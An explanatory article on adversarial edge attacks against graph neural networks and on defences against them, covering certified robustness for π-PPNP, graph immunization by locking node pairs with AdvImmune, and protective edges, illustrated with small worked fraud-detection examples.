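# Protective edges and graph immunization as defences against adversarial attacks on graphs

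## How can changing a few edges mislead a graph neural network, and what can be guaranteed?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that predicts a label for each node of a graph from the node's own features and those of the nodes it is connected to. An attacker can therefore change a prediction by adding or removing a few connections, or edges. Two kinds of defence prepare the graph before an attack. Graph immunization locks chosen connections so that an attacker cannot alter them, while protective edges are new connections that the defender adds to make a prediction harder to change. The value of either defence depends on how much an attacker could otherwise change a prediction, which researchers can compute exactly for one family of GNNs.

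### Graphs, labels and neighbours

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. For a graph with N nodes, the adjacency matrix A is an N × N table with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge runs from node i to node j, and a 0 otherwise. A second table, X, holds the nodes' features. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the features record which words occur in each abstract.

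In node classification, the modeller knows the labels of a few nodes and wants to predict the rest. Labels are usually scarce. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, used citation networks of two to twenty thousand papers but set aside only 20 papers per class for training and validation. Fraud detection is also a node classification problem. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, describe detectors for spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud, in which each node is fraudulent or benign and the edges record how the nodes are related. A review that looks ordinary by itself may look suspicious when the model considers its connections.

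Most GNNs use those connections by averaging. Bahi (2026) explains in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that in each round, every node combines its own state with a summary of its neighbours' states, so after k rounds it has information from up to k steps away. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used early design, typically does two rounds, with trained weights and a simple non-linear function in between. Averaging helps when connected nodes tend to share a label, which is called homophily. Fraudsters reduce homophily by connecting to benign nodes, which is why, according to Choi and colleagues, ordinary GNNs do badly on fraud and specialised detectors exist.

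Averaging over neighbours also makes the network vulnerable. If an attacker adds a fourth neighbour to a node that has three, the new one supplies about a quarter of the neighbours' contribution, regardless of the node's own features.

### What attackers can change

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that a few changes to a graph can make a graph neural network misclassify a target node. Its attack, Nettack, trains a simplified substitute for the model under attack, then repeatedly makes the single change that lowers the target's score most, while keeping the graph's overall distribution of degrees (numbers of edges per node) close to the original. The attack was allowed two more changes than the target's degree, so five for a paper with three citation links. On the Cora citation network, the share of target nodes that a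 GCN classified correctly fell from 0.90 to 0.01. Randomly connecting targets to nodes of other classes left 0.61 correct, so most of the damage came from how Nettack chose its changes.

Nettack can alter features as well as edges, and these figures combine the effects of both. In the same experiments, edge changes alone reduced the share of correct targets on the same network from 0.82 to 0.02 for DeepWalk, an older method that ignores features. The attacker does not need to alter the target directly. When Zügner and colleagues confined the changes to five of the target's neighbours, the GCN's share of correct targets still dropped to 0.67.

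A structural attack adds or removes edges among existing nodes. A node injection attack leaves the existing edges alone and adds malicious nodes, whose features and edges the attacker chooses. Choi and colleagues consider injection more feasible, because altering existing connections requires privileged access to the system, whereas a gang can open fake accounts freely. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that recent research on attacks has moved towards injection.

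Evasion attacks happen after training, when the model's weights are fixed, while poisoning attacks corrupt the training data. The distinction is less clear for graphs than for images because the nodes to classify usually sit in the same graph as the labelled ones and take part in training. For the results above, Zügner and colleagues therefore retrained the victim model on the altered graph, and direct attacks succeeded on almost every target with or without retraining. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) rates poisoning as more damaging than evasion. The guarantees that follow concern evasion.

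### A model simple enough to analyse

Immunization research rests mostly on a single model, π-PPNP. Its parent, PPNP (personalized propagation of neural predictions), comes from Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, who had a different problem in mind. A GCN with many layers averages over so wide an area that it loses sight of each node's own surroundings. They separated the two jobs that a GCN mixes together: a neural network first scores each node from its features alone, and a fixed rule then spreads the scores over the graph. The result was slightly more accurate than a GCN, at 85.3 against 83.4 per cent on the Cora-ML citation network, so the model is a serious classifier and not a toy. Bojchevski and Günnemann then simplified the spreading rule, with similar accuracy, and obtained π-PPNP:

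H = f(X),  Π = (1−α)(I − αD⁻¹A)⁻¹,  Y = softmax(ΠH)

f is the trained neural network, and H is its table of class scores, with one row per node and one column per class. D is a diagonal matrix of each node's number of outgoing edges. Multiplying A by D⁻¹ divides each row by that number, so row i of D⁻¹A gives the probability of reaching each neighbour in one random step from node i. I is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up walks of every length, discounting each step by α, and the factor 1−α makes every row of Π sum to one. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities without changing their order.

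Π is the personalized PageRank matrix, which is defined by random walks on the graph. A walker starts at node t and at each step either follows a random outgoing edge, with probability α, or jumps back to t. Row t of Π, written π(t), gives the share of time the walker spends at each node. The prediction for t is the average of all nodes' class scores, weighted by π(t).

The meaning of α differs between the papers. In PPNP it is the probability of jumping back, whereas in π-PPNP it is the probability of continuing. Bojchevski and Günnemann set it to 0.85 by default, which guarantees a node's own scores only 15 per cent of the weight, and the edges determine how the rest is distributed.

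### Margins, and one edge that reverses a prediction

The margin of node t between two classes is its final score for one minus its final score for the other. For its class y and a rival class c,

m(t) = π(t) · (H_y − H_c)

where H_y and H_c are the columns of H for the two classes. In words: take each node's own preference for y over c, weight it by the time the walker spends there, and add up. If the margin is negative, the model prefers c.

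A made-up example with four accounts shows how this works. Account t is a fraudster, account a is an accomplice, and accounts b and c are honest. Edges run in both directions between t and a, and between b and c. To keep the arithmetic short, let α be 0.5. The attacker adds one edge, from t to b.

| Account | Own fraud score minus honest score | Weight in t's prediction before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
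| t | 1 | 0.667 | 0.571 |
| a | 4 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| b | −7 | 0 | 0.190 |
| c | −4 | 0 | 0.095 |
| **Margin of t** | | **2** | **−0.57** |

The new edge moves about 29 per cent of the weight onto the two honest accounts, and the model now classifies the fraudster as honest, although nothing about t itself has changed. Account c contributes even without an edge to t, because the walker reaches it through b.

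### Which changes the attacker may make

A guarantee requires a precise list of what the attacker may do. Bojchevski and Günnemann distinguish fixed edges, which stay as they are, from fragile edges, which the attacker can add or remove. A fragile edge need not exist yet, since any ordered pair of nodes can be fragile, connected or not. An unconnected pair outside the fragile set stays unconnected. These sets can describe an attacker who can only add edges, if all existing edges are fixed and some unconnected pairs are fragile, or one who can only remove edges, if only existing edges are fragile.

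A local budget b_v caps the number of changes among edges that start at node v, and a global budget B caps the total over the whole graph. Each direction counts separately, so a mutual friendship takes up two pairs.

The worst-case margin is the smallest value of m(t) over all graphs within these limits. If it is positive against every rival class, node t is certified robust, which means no permitted attack can change its prediction. Bojchevski and Günnemann certify the class that the model predicts on the untouched graph, so a certified prediction may still be wrong. They report separately how many nodes are both certified and correctly classified.

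Surviving a known attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a positive worst-case margin. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, whereas the margin covers every attack within the permitted changes, including those nobody has invented yet. In experiments by Zügner and colleagues on a network of political blogs, a GCN still classified 41 per cent of the targets correctly after an attack that follows the model's gradient. Anyone who had tested only that attack would have thought the model fairly sturdy, but Nettack, with the same budget, left 6 per cent correct.

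### Finding the worst permitted graph

Checking every possible graph is impractical, because each fragile edge is either on or off, so F fragile edges give 2^F combinations, and a graph of 2,810 nodes has nearly eight million ordered pairs of nodes. The search can be avoided because, as long as H stays fixed, the margin is a linear function of the walker's visiting times. Bojchevski and Günnemann could therefore treat the attack as a Markov decision process, in which the attacker chooses which fragile edges to leave open at each node so that the walker collects as much reward as possible. The reward r at each node is −(H_y − H_c), the amount by which the node's score for the rival class c exceeds its score for class y.

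With local budgets only, a method called policy iteration solves the problem:

1. Start from any selection of changes, for example none, and build the corresponding graph.
2. Solve (I − αD⁻¹A)x = r. The number x_i is the total discounted reward of a walk that begins at node i, and multiplying it by −(1−α) returns the margin of i.
3. Score every fragile pair. If the original graph has no edge from i to j, the score is x_j minus (x_i − r_i)/α; if it has one, the sign is reversed. The subtracted term equals the average of x over i's current neighbours, so an edge is worth adding if it leads somewhere better than average for the attacker, and worth removing if it leads somewhere worse.
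4. At each node keep the changes with the highest positive scores, up to the local budget.
5. Rebuild the graph with the selected changes and repeat from step 2 until the selection stays the same.

In the four-account case, suppose the attacker may add one edge from t, either to b or to c, and everything else is fixed. On the original graph, x is −4 for t, −6 for a, 12 for b and 10 for c. The only neighbour of t is a, so the average over t's neighbours is −6. The edge to b scores 12 + 6 = 18 and the edge to c scores 16, so the procedure selects the edge to b. In the next round, the average rises to about 4.3, and the scores are 7.7 for b and 5.7 for c. The selection does not change, so the procedure stops. The worst-case margin is −0.57, so t is not certified, and adding the selected edge is a successful attack.

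Choosing greedily at each node gives the optimum here because each node has its own budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that the procedure finds the worst graph, and that the number of rounds does not grow with the size of the graph. The worst graph is the same for every node, since the best changes do not depend on where the walker starts, so one run is enough for each ordered pair of classes. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2021) count K × (K−1) runs for K classes in *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs*. Cora-ML has seven classes, so 42 runs certify all its nodes. The computation took a few seconds on artificial graphs of more than 10,000 nodes.

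Under a global budget, changes at different nodes count towards the same limit. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the exact problem then becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method for solving it is known or expected. They replace it with an easier linear program whose answer never exceeds the true worst-case margin, so a positive answer still certifies the node. A negative answer is inconclusive, because it may depend on a combination of changes that no real attacker could make. With local budgets alone, a negative margin always comes with a working attack.

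### How much the certificates cover in practice

The share of certified nodes depends heavily on the limits chosen. In experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann set each node's local budget to its degree plus an attack strength s, minus 11, with a minimum of zero. At s = 6, a node with five or fewer edges has a budget of zero, so it can be attacked only through changes to other nodes' edges. They also ruled out changes to a set of edges that kept the whole graph connected, partly to simplify the mathematics. A real attacker would have no reason to respect either limit, so a percentage of certified nodes means little unless the budget is reported with it.

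Far more nodes were certifiable against an attacker who could only remove edges than against one who could also add them. Nodes were also certifiable more often when most of the nodes within two steps shared their class. This fits the idea of a weighted average, since redirecting the walker locally changes little if it meets the same class almost everywhere nearby. Lowering α also made more nodes certifiable, because the walker then strays less from its starting point, and it reduced accuracy by no more than 0.5 per cent. Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend setting α as low as accuracy allows. They also used the worst-case margins for robust training, which changes the model's weights but not the graph.

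### What the certificate leaves out

The calculation holds H fixed, but H is computed from the node features. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who changes features as well as edges, as Nettack does in its full form. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) certifies robustness to feature changes on a fixed graph. Even together, the two certificates don't cover an attacker who changes both features and edges, a case that Bojchevski and Günnemann left to future work.

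Because the certificate assumes H is fixed, it also does not cover poisoning, in which an attacker alters edges before training. The network f is trained with the spreading step in place, so altered edges would change its weights and therefore H, and a certificate computed from the old scores would no longer apply.

The omission of new nodes is more serious, because fraudsters can easily create accounts. The certificate considers only graphs with the same nodes as the original. An injected account adds a row and a column to A, and a row to H that depends on features the attacker chose, and the certificate covers none of these changes. Locking individual node pairs has the same gap, because a defender can lock only pairs of nodes that already exist, as Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness*.

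Finally, the method needs a model whose scores are linear in personalized PageRank. Besides π-PPNP, this includes label propagation, which spreads the known labels over the graph, and a version of feature propagation, which spreads the features before a simple classifier is applied to them. An ordinary GCN does not qualify because it applies a non-linear function between rounds of averaging. For such models, researchers can use randomized smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee for a vote over randomly altered copies of the graph, or exact verification with constraint solvers. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) describes verification as still limited to very small GNNs.

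## Does immunizing a graph mean adding edges or locking them?

Immunizing a graph means locking some of its node pairs. The defender chooses which pairs to move from the fragile set to the fixed set, and the attacker then cannot add or remove an edge between them. Tao and colleagues add no edges in either the 2021 paper that introduced graph immunization or its 2023 extension. Adding protective edges, by contrast, changes the graph before any attack.

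The vocabulary makes the two defences easy to confuse. Tao and colleagues write of vaccinating node pairs, "connected or unconnected", and a reader could take vaccinating an unconnected pair to mean connecting it. The 2021 formula can mislead in the same way, since one of its steps puts edges into the graph:

Ê = (Ẽ ∪ C) \ U

Ẽ is the set of edges after the attack, C is the set of locked edges, and U is the set of locked non-edges (pairs of nodes with no edge between them). The union with C restores any locked edge that the attacker deleted, and subtracting U removes any edge that the attacker added between a locked pair. Every edge in C comes from the original graph, so the defender adds no new edges.

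### The lock as a mask

The 2023 paper by Tao and colleagues expresses the same operation with matrices:

Â = A + A′ ∘ M

A is the adjacency matrix of the original graph. A′ records the attacker's changes, with 1 for an added edge, −1 for a removed edge and 0 elsewhere. The mask M is a matrix of the same size, with 0 for a locked pair of nodes and 1 for a pair open to attack. The symbol ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, so a 0 in M cancels any change the attacker made to that pair.

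Suppose the attacker tries to delete an existing edge. If the pair is open, its entry becomes 1 + (−1 × 1) = 0, and the edge disappears. If the pair is locked, the entry is 1 + (−1 × 0) = 1, and the edge remains. If the attacker tries to add an edge to a locked pair that has none, the entry stays at 0 + (1 × 0) = 0. When nobody attacks, A′ contains only zeros, so Â equals A regardless of which pairs are locked.

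M starts as a table of ones, and the immune budget limits how many zeros the defender may place in it. A zero in row i and column j locks the edge from i to j but not the edge from j to i, so locking a mutual friendship takes two zeros.

Most of the locks have to go on node pairs with no edge between them if the attacker can add edges as well as remove them. In that setting, Tao and colleagues gave the defender a budget of 1 per cent of all node pairs. On the Cora-ML citation network this is about 79,000 locks, roughly ten times the number of edges in the graph. Only about 30 per cent of the changes in the worst-case graphs were removals. A defender who protected only existing edges would therefore miss the larger part of the problem, which is stopping the attacker from connecting the wrong nodes.

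### Why a lock cannot lower the worst case

Let Q be the set of graphs that the attacker can produce without any locks, and Q_M the set that remains once the mask M is in place. Locks only rule changes out, so every graph in Q_M also belongs to Q. The lowest value in part of a set cannot be lower than the lowest value in the whole set, which gives

min over Q_M of m(t) ≥ min over Q of m(t)

for every node t. The worst-case margin can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall.

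The inequality holds even if an attacker who finds one pair locked changes another pair instead. The attacker could already have made that other change before the defender locked anything, so the original worst case includes it. The inequality also holds for all nodes at once, so protecting one node never lowers another node's worst-case margin.

This argument applies to any model that computes its scores from the final graph, including an ordinary graph convolutional network, and not just to π-PPNP, the model for which Bojchevski and Günnemann compute exact certificates. The certificate is needed only to calculate how much a given lock raises the worst-case margin and whether the increase is enough to certify a node.

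Locking edges cannot raise the worst-case margin above the margin on the clean graph, because the attacker can always choose to do nothing. Even a completely locked graph gives the same predictions as before, including the mistakes. If the model already classifies a fraudster as an honest customer, immunization may make that error harder to change, because the certificate protects whatever class the model predicts.

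The formula implies that locking leaves predictions on the unattacked graph unchanged, and the reported accuracies are consistent with this. In the 2021 experiments, accuracy without an attack was 83.7 per cent on Cora-ML and 90.5 per cent on a network of Reddit posts, with or without locks.

However, the guarantee covers only the worst permitted attack, and locks can still lower accuracy under a weaker one. Tao and colleagues tested locks on 5 per cent of node pairs against metattack, a gradient-based attack that could change up to 20 per cent of the edges. On the Citeseer citation network, the locks lowered accuracy after the attack from 64.2 to 61.4 per cent. They made almost no difference on Cora-ML (70.3 per cent without locks and 70.4 with them), and on Reddit they raised accuracy from 67.2 to 70.8 per cent.

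The Citeseer result is consistent with the inequality because metattack is a heuristic search and may not find the worst graph. Some of its changes may accidentally help individual nodes. If the mask blocks one of those changes but not the harmful ones, a node ends up worse off than it would have been without locks, though no worse off than in the original worst case.

### Why added edges carry neither guarantee

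A protective edge changes A itself. In π-PPNP, a new edge from node i redirects part of every random walk that passes through i, so it can shift the predictions of many nodes, not only the one the defender wanted to protect. The clean predictions may get better or worse, so the defender has to check them again.

The damage can occur without any attacker. Suppose a node u has features that point to the wrong class, with a score of +1, and two neighbours that each score −1. If the model averages the scores of a node and its neighbours, u gets a negative average and the correct label. A defender then connects u to another node with a score of +1, to strengthen that other node. If the edge works in both directions, the scores of u and its neighbours now sum to zero, and u's prediction is no longer secure.

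The worst-case argument also fails. An attacker can reach different graphs from the altered graph than from the original, and neither set has to contain the other. An attacker with a large enough budget may also delete the protective edge first and then continue the attack.

Adding edges can also increase the number of changes an attacker is allowed to make. In the setting where edges can be both added and removed, Tao and colleagues let the attacker change D − 6 node pairs at a node with D edges, or none if D is below six. A node with eight edges faces two changes, but if the defender adds two edges and the rule stays the same, it faces four. Real attackers don't follow this rule, but in a certificate that uses it, the larger budget could cancel out the benefit of the new edges. Locking edges avoids this problem because it doesn't change D.

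*Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation and Attack* (2024) makes the more general point that some methods add or remove edges to make a model more accurate, while attackers do so to make it fail. It describes a procedure that ranks possible edge changes by priority and uses the ranking for either purpose. An added edge is therefore protective only because of where the defender puts it, and the conditions for a good placement need separate analysis.

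In return, added edges can raise a node's margin above its value on the clean graph, which locks cannot do. The attacker then has a larger margin to overcome.

### One node, two defences

A small invented example shows how much each approach requires. It replaces personalized PageRank with a single round of plain averaging, so a node's margin is the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. The node under attack scores +1 and has two friendly neighbours, which also score +1, and one hostile neighbour, which scores −1. Its margin is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The attacker could also connect it to fifty other hostile nodes in the graph, each with a score of −1.

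The margin is positive exactly when the total of the scores is positive, and the total is easier to follow. It starts at 2, and deleting a friendly neighbour or adding a hostile one lowers it by 1. Any two such changes bring it to zero, where the node no longer counts as certified.

The table gives the lowest total an attacker can reach when limited to the changes in each column. The attacker may also make fewer changes.

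| Defence | No attack | Two deletions | Two additions | One deletion and one addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock one friendly edge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lock both friendly edges | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lock 49 of the 50 hostile non-edges | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lock both friendly edges and 49 non-edges | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add two friendly neighbours | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Locking one friendly edge is enough to protect the node from an attacker who can only delete edges. Whatever the attack budget, the node keeps its own score and one friendly neighbour, which together outweigh the hostile neighbour. The lock does not help against an attacker who can also add edges. That attacker can delete the other friendly edge and connect one hostile node, bringing the node's total score to zero in two changes, the same number as without the lock.

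Defending by locking non-edges takes many locks because the hostile nodes are interchangeable. The attacker can use any two of the fifty that remain available, so preventing two additions takes 49 locks. Even then, one addition and one deletion still succeed. Complete protection takes at least 51 locks, either on both friendly edges and 49 non-edges, or on one friendly edge and all fifty non-edges.

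Two added friendly neighbours do better than 49 locks here. They raise the total to 4 and the margin to about 0.67, so the attacker needs four changes instead of two. An attacker with a budget of four still succeeds, however, whereas the 51 locks hold against any budget. The choice depends on how many changes the attacker can make and whether the defender can actually stop 49 hostile accounts from connecting to the node. The mask can't settle the second point, because it treats every lock as holding.

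The second row of the table also shows why it matters when the attacker learns about the locks. In the 2021 formulation, Tao and colleagues compute the worst graph and then apply the mask. If the attacker had planned two deletions, the lock would block one of them and the total would stop at 1. In the 2023 formulation, the attacker chooses among the changes the locks allow, and would replace the blocked deletion with an addition. This is an adaptive attack, made with knowledge of the defence, and a certificate that did not account for it would overstate the protection.

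### Two or three locks in a karate club

Both papers illustrate immunization on the karate club network, a standard small example. It records friendships among 34 members of a club that split into two factions, which serve as the two classes. In 2021, Tao and colleagues locked three edges, and nine more nodes became certified robust. In the 2023 version, locking two edges made four more nodes certified robust.

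For the 2023 case, Tao and colleagues explain why those two edges matter. One joins node 28 to node 33, and the other joins node 13 to node 0. Nodes 33 and 0 have the most connections in the network, and each locked edge joins two nodes of the same class. Node 28 is also linked to node 2, which belongs to the other class. If an attacker deleted the edge to node 33, node 2 would have more influence on the prediction for node 28 and might reverse it. Node 13 is similarly vulnerable because it is also linked to node 33, which is in the opposite class.

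This works the same way as the first lock in the averaging example. A node with links to both sides relies on a few edges to its own side, and locking one of them keeps that edge's weight in the average. The gains shouldn't be assumed to carry over to larger networks, because the club has few possible connections compared with a citation network of thousands of papers.

### Where the vaccination metaphor comes from

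Network researchers used "immunization" to mean protection against epidemics long before anyone applied the word to graph neural networks. In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections that spread along a network's links. An immune node cannot catch the infection, so it does not pass it on.

They found that immunizing about 38.5 per cent of nodes at random ended the epidemic in networks where all nodes had similar numbers of links. In scale-free networks, where a few nodes have very many links, random immunization failed unless it covered almost every node. Immunizing the best-connected nodes first reduced the requirement to about 16 per cent. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* proposes a way to reach well-connected nodes without a map of the network, by immunizing random acquaintances of randomly chosen nodes.

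In this older literature, immunizing a graph means removing nodes or edges, not adding edges. In *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius to Control Epidemic Spread*, Saha, Adiga and colleagues model vaccination as removing nodes and quarantine as removing edges. In *Eigen-Optimization on Large Graphs by Edge Manipulation* (2016), Chen, Tong and colleagues delete edges to contain malware, and add them when the goal is to help something spread, such as news of a product.

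Locking an edge stops an attacker from changing the connection, but the edge still passes class scores between its two nodes as before. In this respect it differs from vaccination, which stops a person from transmitting the infection. As in epidemic control, the choice of targets matters, because a few well-placed locks can protect many nodes while the same number placed at random may protect almost none.

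## Which node pairs should be locked, and how many more predictions does that guarantee?

The pairs most worth locking are those whose change would do the most damage in the strongest attack. AdvImmune, an algorithm introduced by Tao and colleagues in 2021, looks for them by simulating that attack and ranking its changes. On the Cora-ML citation network, locking 1 per cent of all node pairs doubled the share of certified nodes from 13 to 26 per cent, but this required about 79,000 locks in a network of 2,810 papers. The algorithm locks pairs without adding any edges.

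### Why the defender cannot try every combination

Cora-ML has 7,896,100 ordered pairs of nodes. A defender with two locks could place them in about 31 trillion ways. With 79 locks, or 0.001 per cent of the pairs, the number of possible selections has more than 400 digits. For each selection, the defender would have to work out the attacker's best response, which takes 42 runs of policy iteration on Cora-ML.

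The value of one lock depends on which others are in place, so ranking pairs by how far each single lock raises the worst case does not work, although it takes much less computation. In the earlier averaging example, the attacker could connect the target to any of fifty interchangeable hostile nodes. The ranking would have scored every lock on those nodes at zero, because against two additions the first 48 locks achieved nothing and only the 49th raised the worst case.

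A node pair is also either locked or not, so gradient-based optimization can't be applied directly. AdvImmune therefore treats the entries of the mask M as continuous values between 0 and 1 when it calculates a gradient, but its updates only change entries from 1 to 0.

### How AdvImmune chooses a lock

The defender wants a mask that makes the following total as large as possible:

J(M) = Σₜ min over k ≠ yₜ of [ min over Q_M of m(t) ]

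For each node t, the inner minimum is the worst-case margin against a rival class k over all graphs the locks still allow. The outer minimum is the smallest of these margins across all rival classes, and the sum adds it up over all nodes.

AdvImmune-Edge, the 2023 version by Tao and colleagues, proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a mask of ones, so that every pair is open to attack.
2. For each ordered pair of classes, find the worst graph that the attacker can produce under the current locks.
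3. For each node, pick the rival class with the smallest worst-case margin.
4. Calculate the gradient of J with respect to every entry of the mask. A lock lowers an entry, so a negative gradient means that locking the pair would raise the total.
5. Lock the pair with the most negative gradient, leaving out pairs that already have a lock.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, returning to step 2 only at intervals.

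The 2021 version performed step 2 once, before the first lock. Tao and colleagues call the gradient a meta-gradient because the mask is a setting of the problem rather than one of the model's trained weights.

The mask M affects the graph only through the formula Â = A + A′ ∘ M. If the simulated attack does not change a node pair, that pair's entry in A′ is zero, so changing its mask value has no effect and its gradient is zero. AdvImmune therefore chooses only among the pairs that the attack changes.

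For π-PPNP, the gradient has a form that shows what makes a pair valuable. Take the nodes that share one class and one most dangerous rival. Their contribution to the value of locking the pair from i to j, which is the gradient with its sign reversed, is

V(i, j) = A′(i, j) · (α / dᵢ) · (xⱼ − x̄ᵢ) · Σₜ πₜ(i)

Here dᵢ is the number of edges leaving i in the attacked graph. As in policy iteration, xⱼ is the attacker's total discounted reward for a walk that starts at j, and x̄ᵢ is the average of xⱼ over the neighbours of i. The final sum is the time that walkers from all these nodes spend at i. An added edge has A′ = 1 and a removed edge has A′ = −1.

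A lock is worth more when many walkers pass through i, when i has few other edges to dilute the change, and when j leads somewhere very different from i's other neighbours. The defender should prevent the edge if j is much better for the attacker than those neighbours, and keep it if j is much worse.

### What happens when the attacker responds to a lock

The earlier example with four accounts shows why AdvImmune-Edge repeats the simulated attack. The attacker may connect the fraudster t, whose accomplice is a, to one of the honest accounts, b or c. The edge to b does more damage. Accounts b and c have no edges leading to the fraudsters, so their margins stay the same throughout.

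| Locks and attack | Margin of t | Margin of a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lock, attacker adds t to b | −0.57 | 1.71 | 1.14 |
| t to b locked, attacker does nothing else | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| t to b locked, attacker adds t to c | −0.29 | 1.86 | 1.57 |
| Both pairs locked | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The formula gives 1.65 for locking the pair from t to b. If the attack doesn't otherwise change, the sum rises by 3.86, much more than 1.65, because the lock removes the new edge entirely while the gradient measures only the effect of weakening it slightly. If the attacker responds by connecting t to c, the sum rises by only 0.43, and t's worst-case margin is still negative.

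An algorithm that simulated the attack only once would now have no basis for choosing the next pair to lock. That attack changed only the edge to b, so every remaining pair has a gradient of zero. In a new simulation, the attack changes the edge to c. Locking that pair as well returns the margin of t to 2 and certifies the node.

AdvImmune-Edge simulates a new attack about 100 times during the selection, at equal intervals. On Cora-ML, each simulated attack is therefore used to choose about 790 locks when the budget is 1 per cent of pairs, and about 3,950 when it is 5 per cent. Between simulations, the algorithm ranks pairs as if the attacker could not respond to the new locks.

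This error can be useful. With fifty interchangeable hostile nodes, an exact calculation would show no gain from the first lock, because the attacker would switch to another node. The gradient gives a positive value to the pairs the attacker is currently using, so the algorithm locks those, finds their replacements in the next simulation, and can continue through the fifty until the attacker has no alternatives left.

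Tao and colleagues recompute the worst-case graph with all the locks in place and base the final certificate on it. Choosing locks against an outdated attack can therefore waste some of them, but it cannot inflate the number of certified nodes in the 2023 results. The 2021 formula, taken literally, would overstate the protection by using the second row of the table when the third is the true worst case, so the 2023 results are safer to rely on.

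### Larger margins do not always mean more certificates

AdvImmune maximizes the sum of the worst-case margins, but a defender usually cares about how many nodes have a positive margin and are therefore certified. Suppose one lock would raise a node's worst-case margin from 1 to 3, and another would raise a different node's from −0.1 to 0.1. The algorithm chooses the first lock because it adds 2 to the sum rather than 0.2, even though only the second would certify another node.

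With the four accounts, too, locking the pair from t to b improves the sum even after the attacker responds, but the number of certified accounts stays the same.

This choice of target is practical because the number of certified nodes changes only when a margin crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and would not help to rank the pairs. Large positive margins also have some value because they leave some slack against an attacker with a bigger budget. But the published gains in certified nodes come from optimizing a slightly different quantity, and a defender who wanted as many certificates as possible could probably do better with a target that gives less weight to nodes whose margins are far from zero.

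The sum is also pessimistic because it combines the worst graph for each node. Those graphs can differ between class pairs, with up to 42 of them on Cora-ML, but a real attacker has to choose one. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) describes collective certificates, which assume an attacker who tries to change many predictions with a single set of changes. These certificates can guarantee more predictions in total because a single set of changes can't be the worst case for every node. AdvImmune doesn't use collective certificates, so more nodes may survive any one attack than its figures indicate.

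### What the calculation costs

Tao and colleagues give the computational complexity as O(c·K²·T + D_E·N²), where c is the number of simulated attacks, K the number of classes, D_E the number of locks and N the number of nodes. T, the computation needed for one run of the model, grows with N³ because π-PPNP inverts an N × N matrix.

On Cora-ML, N³ is about 22 billion, and multiplying by 42 class pairs and 100 simulations gives roughly 93 trillion operations, ignoring constant factors. Ranking the pairs for 79,000 locks adds only about 0.6 trillion. The simulated attacks account for nearly all of the computation, which explains why AdvImmune-Edge does not repeat them after every lock. Doing so would take about 79,000 simulations instead of 100, and Tao and colleagues rule out a similar approach for node pairs because it would require too much computation.

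Because the work grows cubically, a network with ten times as many nodes needs about a thousand times as much. Some of this work may be avoidable. Bojchevski and Günnemann compute certificates by solving a sparse system of equations instead of inverting the matrix, which is much faster when most pairs have no edge. The gradient formula might also allow less work, since only the pairs in the simulated attack can have a nonzero value.

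The budget would remain a problem even with faster computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. Locking 1 per cent of pairs means 28 locks per node on Cora-ML and 10,000 per node in a network of a million accounts, so results given as a percentage of pairs cannot simply be applied to a larger network.

### The networks and the attacker in the experiments

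Tao and colleagues used the same three networks in both papers: Citeseer, Cora-ML and Reddit. In the Reddit network, edges connect related posts, and each post's label is the community it belongs to. The table converts the immune budgets into numbers of locks.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,110 | 2,810 | 3,069 |
| Edges | 3,668 | 7,981 | 7,009 |
| Average edges per node | 3.5 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
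| Locks at 1% of ordered pairs | 44,521 | 78,961 | 94,188 |
| Locks at 1%, relative to edges | 12 times | 10 times | 13 times |
| Locks at 5% of ordered pairs | 222,605 | 394,805 | 470,938 |
| Locks at 5%, relative to edges | 61 times | 49 times | 67 times |

Locking every existing edge in Cora-ML in both directions takes about 16,000 locks. A budget of 1 per cent allows 79,000 locks, so at least 63,000 of them must go on pairs with no edge. At 5 per cent, at least 379,000 must go on such pairs.

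The simulated attacker knows the graph, the trained model and its outputs, and acts after training. In the harder setting, it can add edges as well as remove them, and the number of changes at each node is limited to the node's degree minus 6. Bojchevski and Günnemann used the same kind of rule with an adjustable attack strength, which would be 5 here. There is no separate limit on total changes across the graph, so the worst-case margins are exact.

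The rule allows the attacker up to 14 changes at a node with 20 edges, but none at a node with six or fewer. Nodes in all three networks average fewer than six edges, so the attacker can affect a typical node only by changing the edges of better-connected ones.

The experiments also protect some edges before AdvImmune places any locks. As in the certificate they build on, a spanning tree (a smallest set of edges that keeps all the nodes connected) stays fixed. In a connected graph with N nodes, this tree has N − 1 edges, which is 35 per cent of the edges on Cora-ML, 44 per cent on Reddit and 57 per cent on Citeseer. A real defender would need a way to protect these edges too.

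The certificates apply to the model's predicted classes, which are wrong for roughly one paper in six on Cora-ML, so some of the additional certificates there may protect incorrect predictions.

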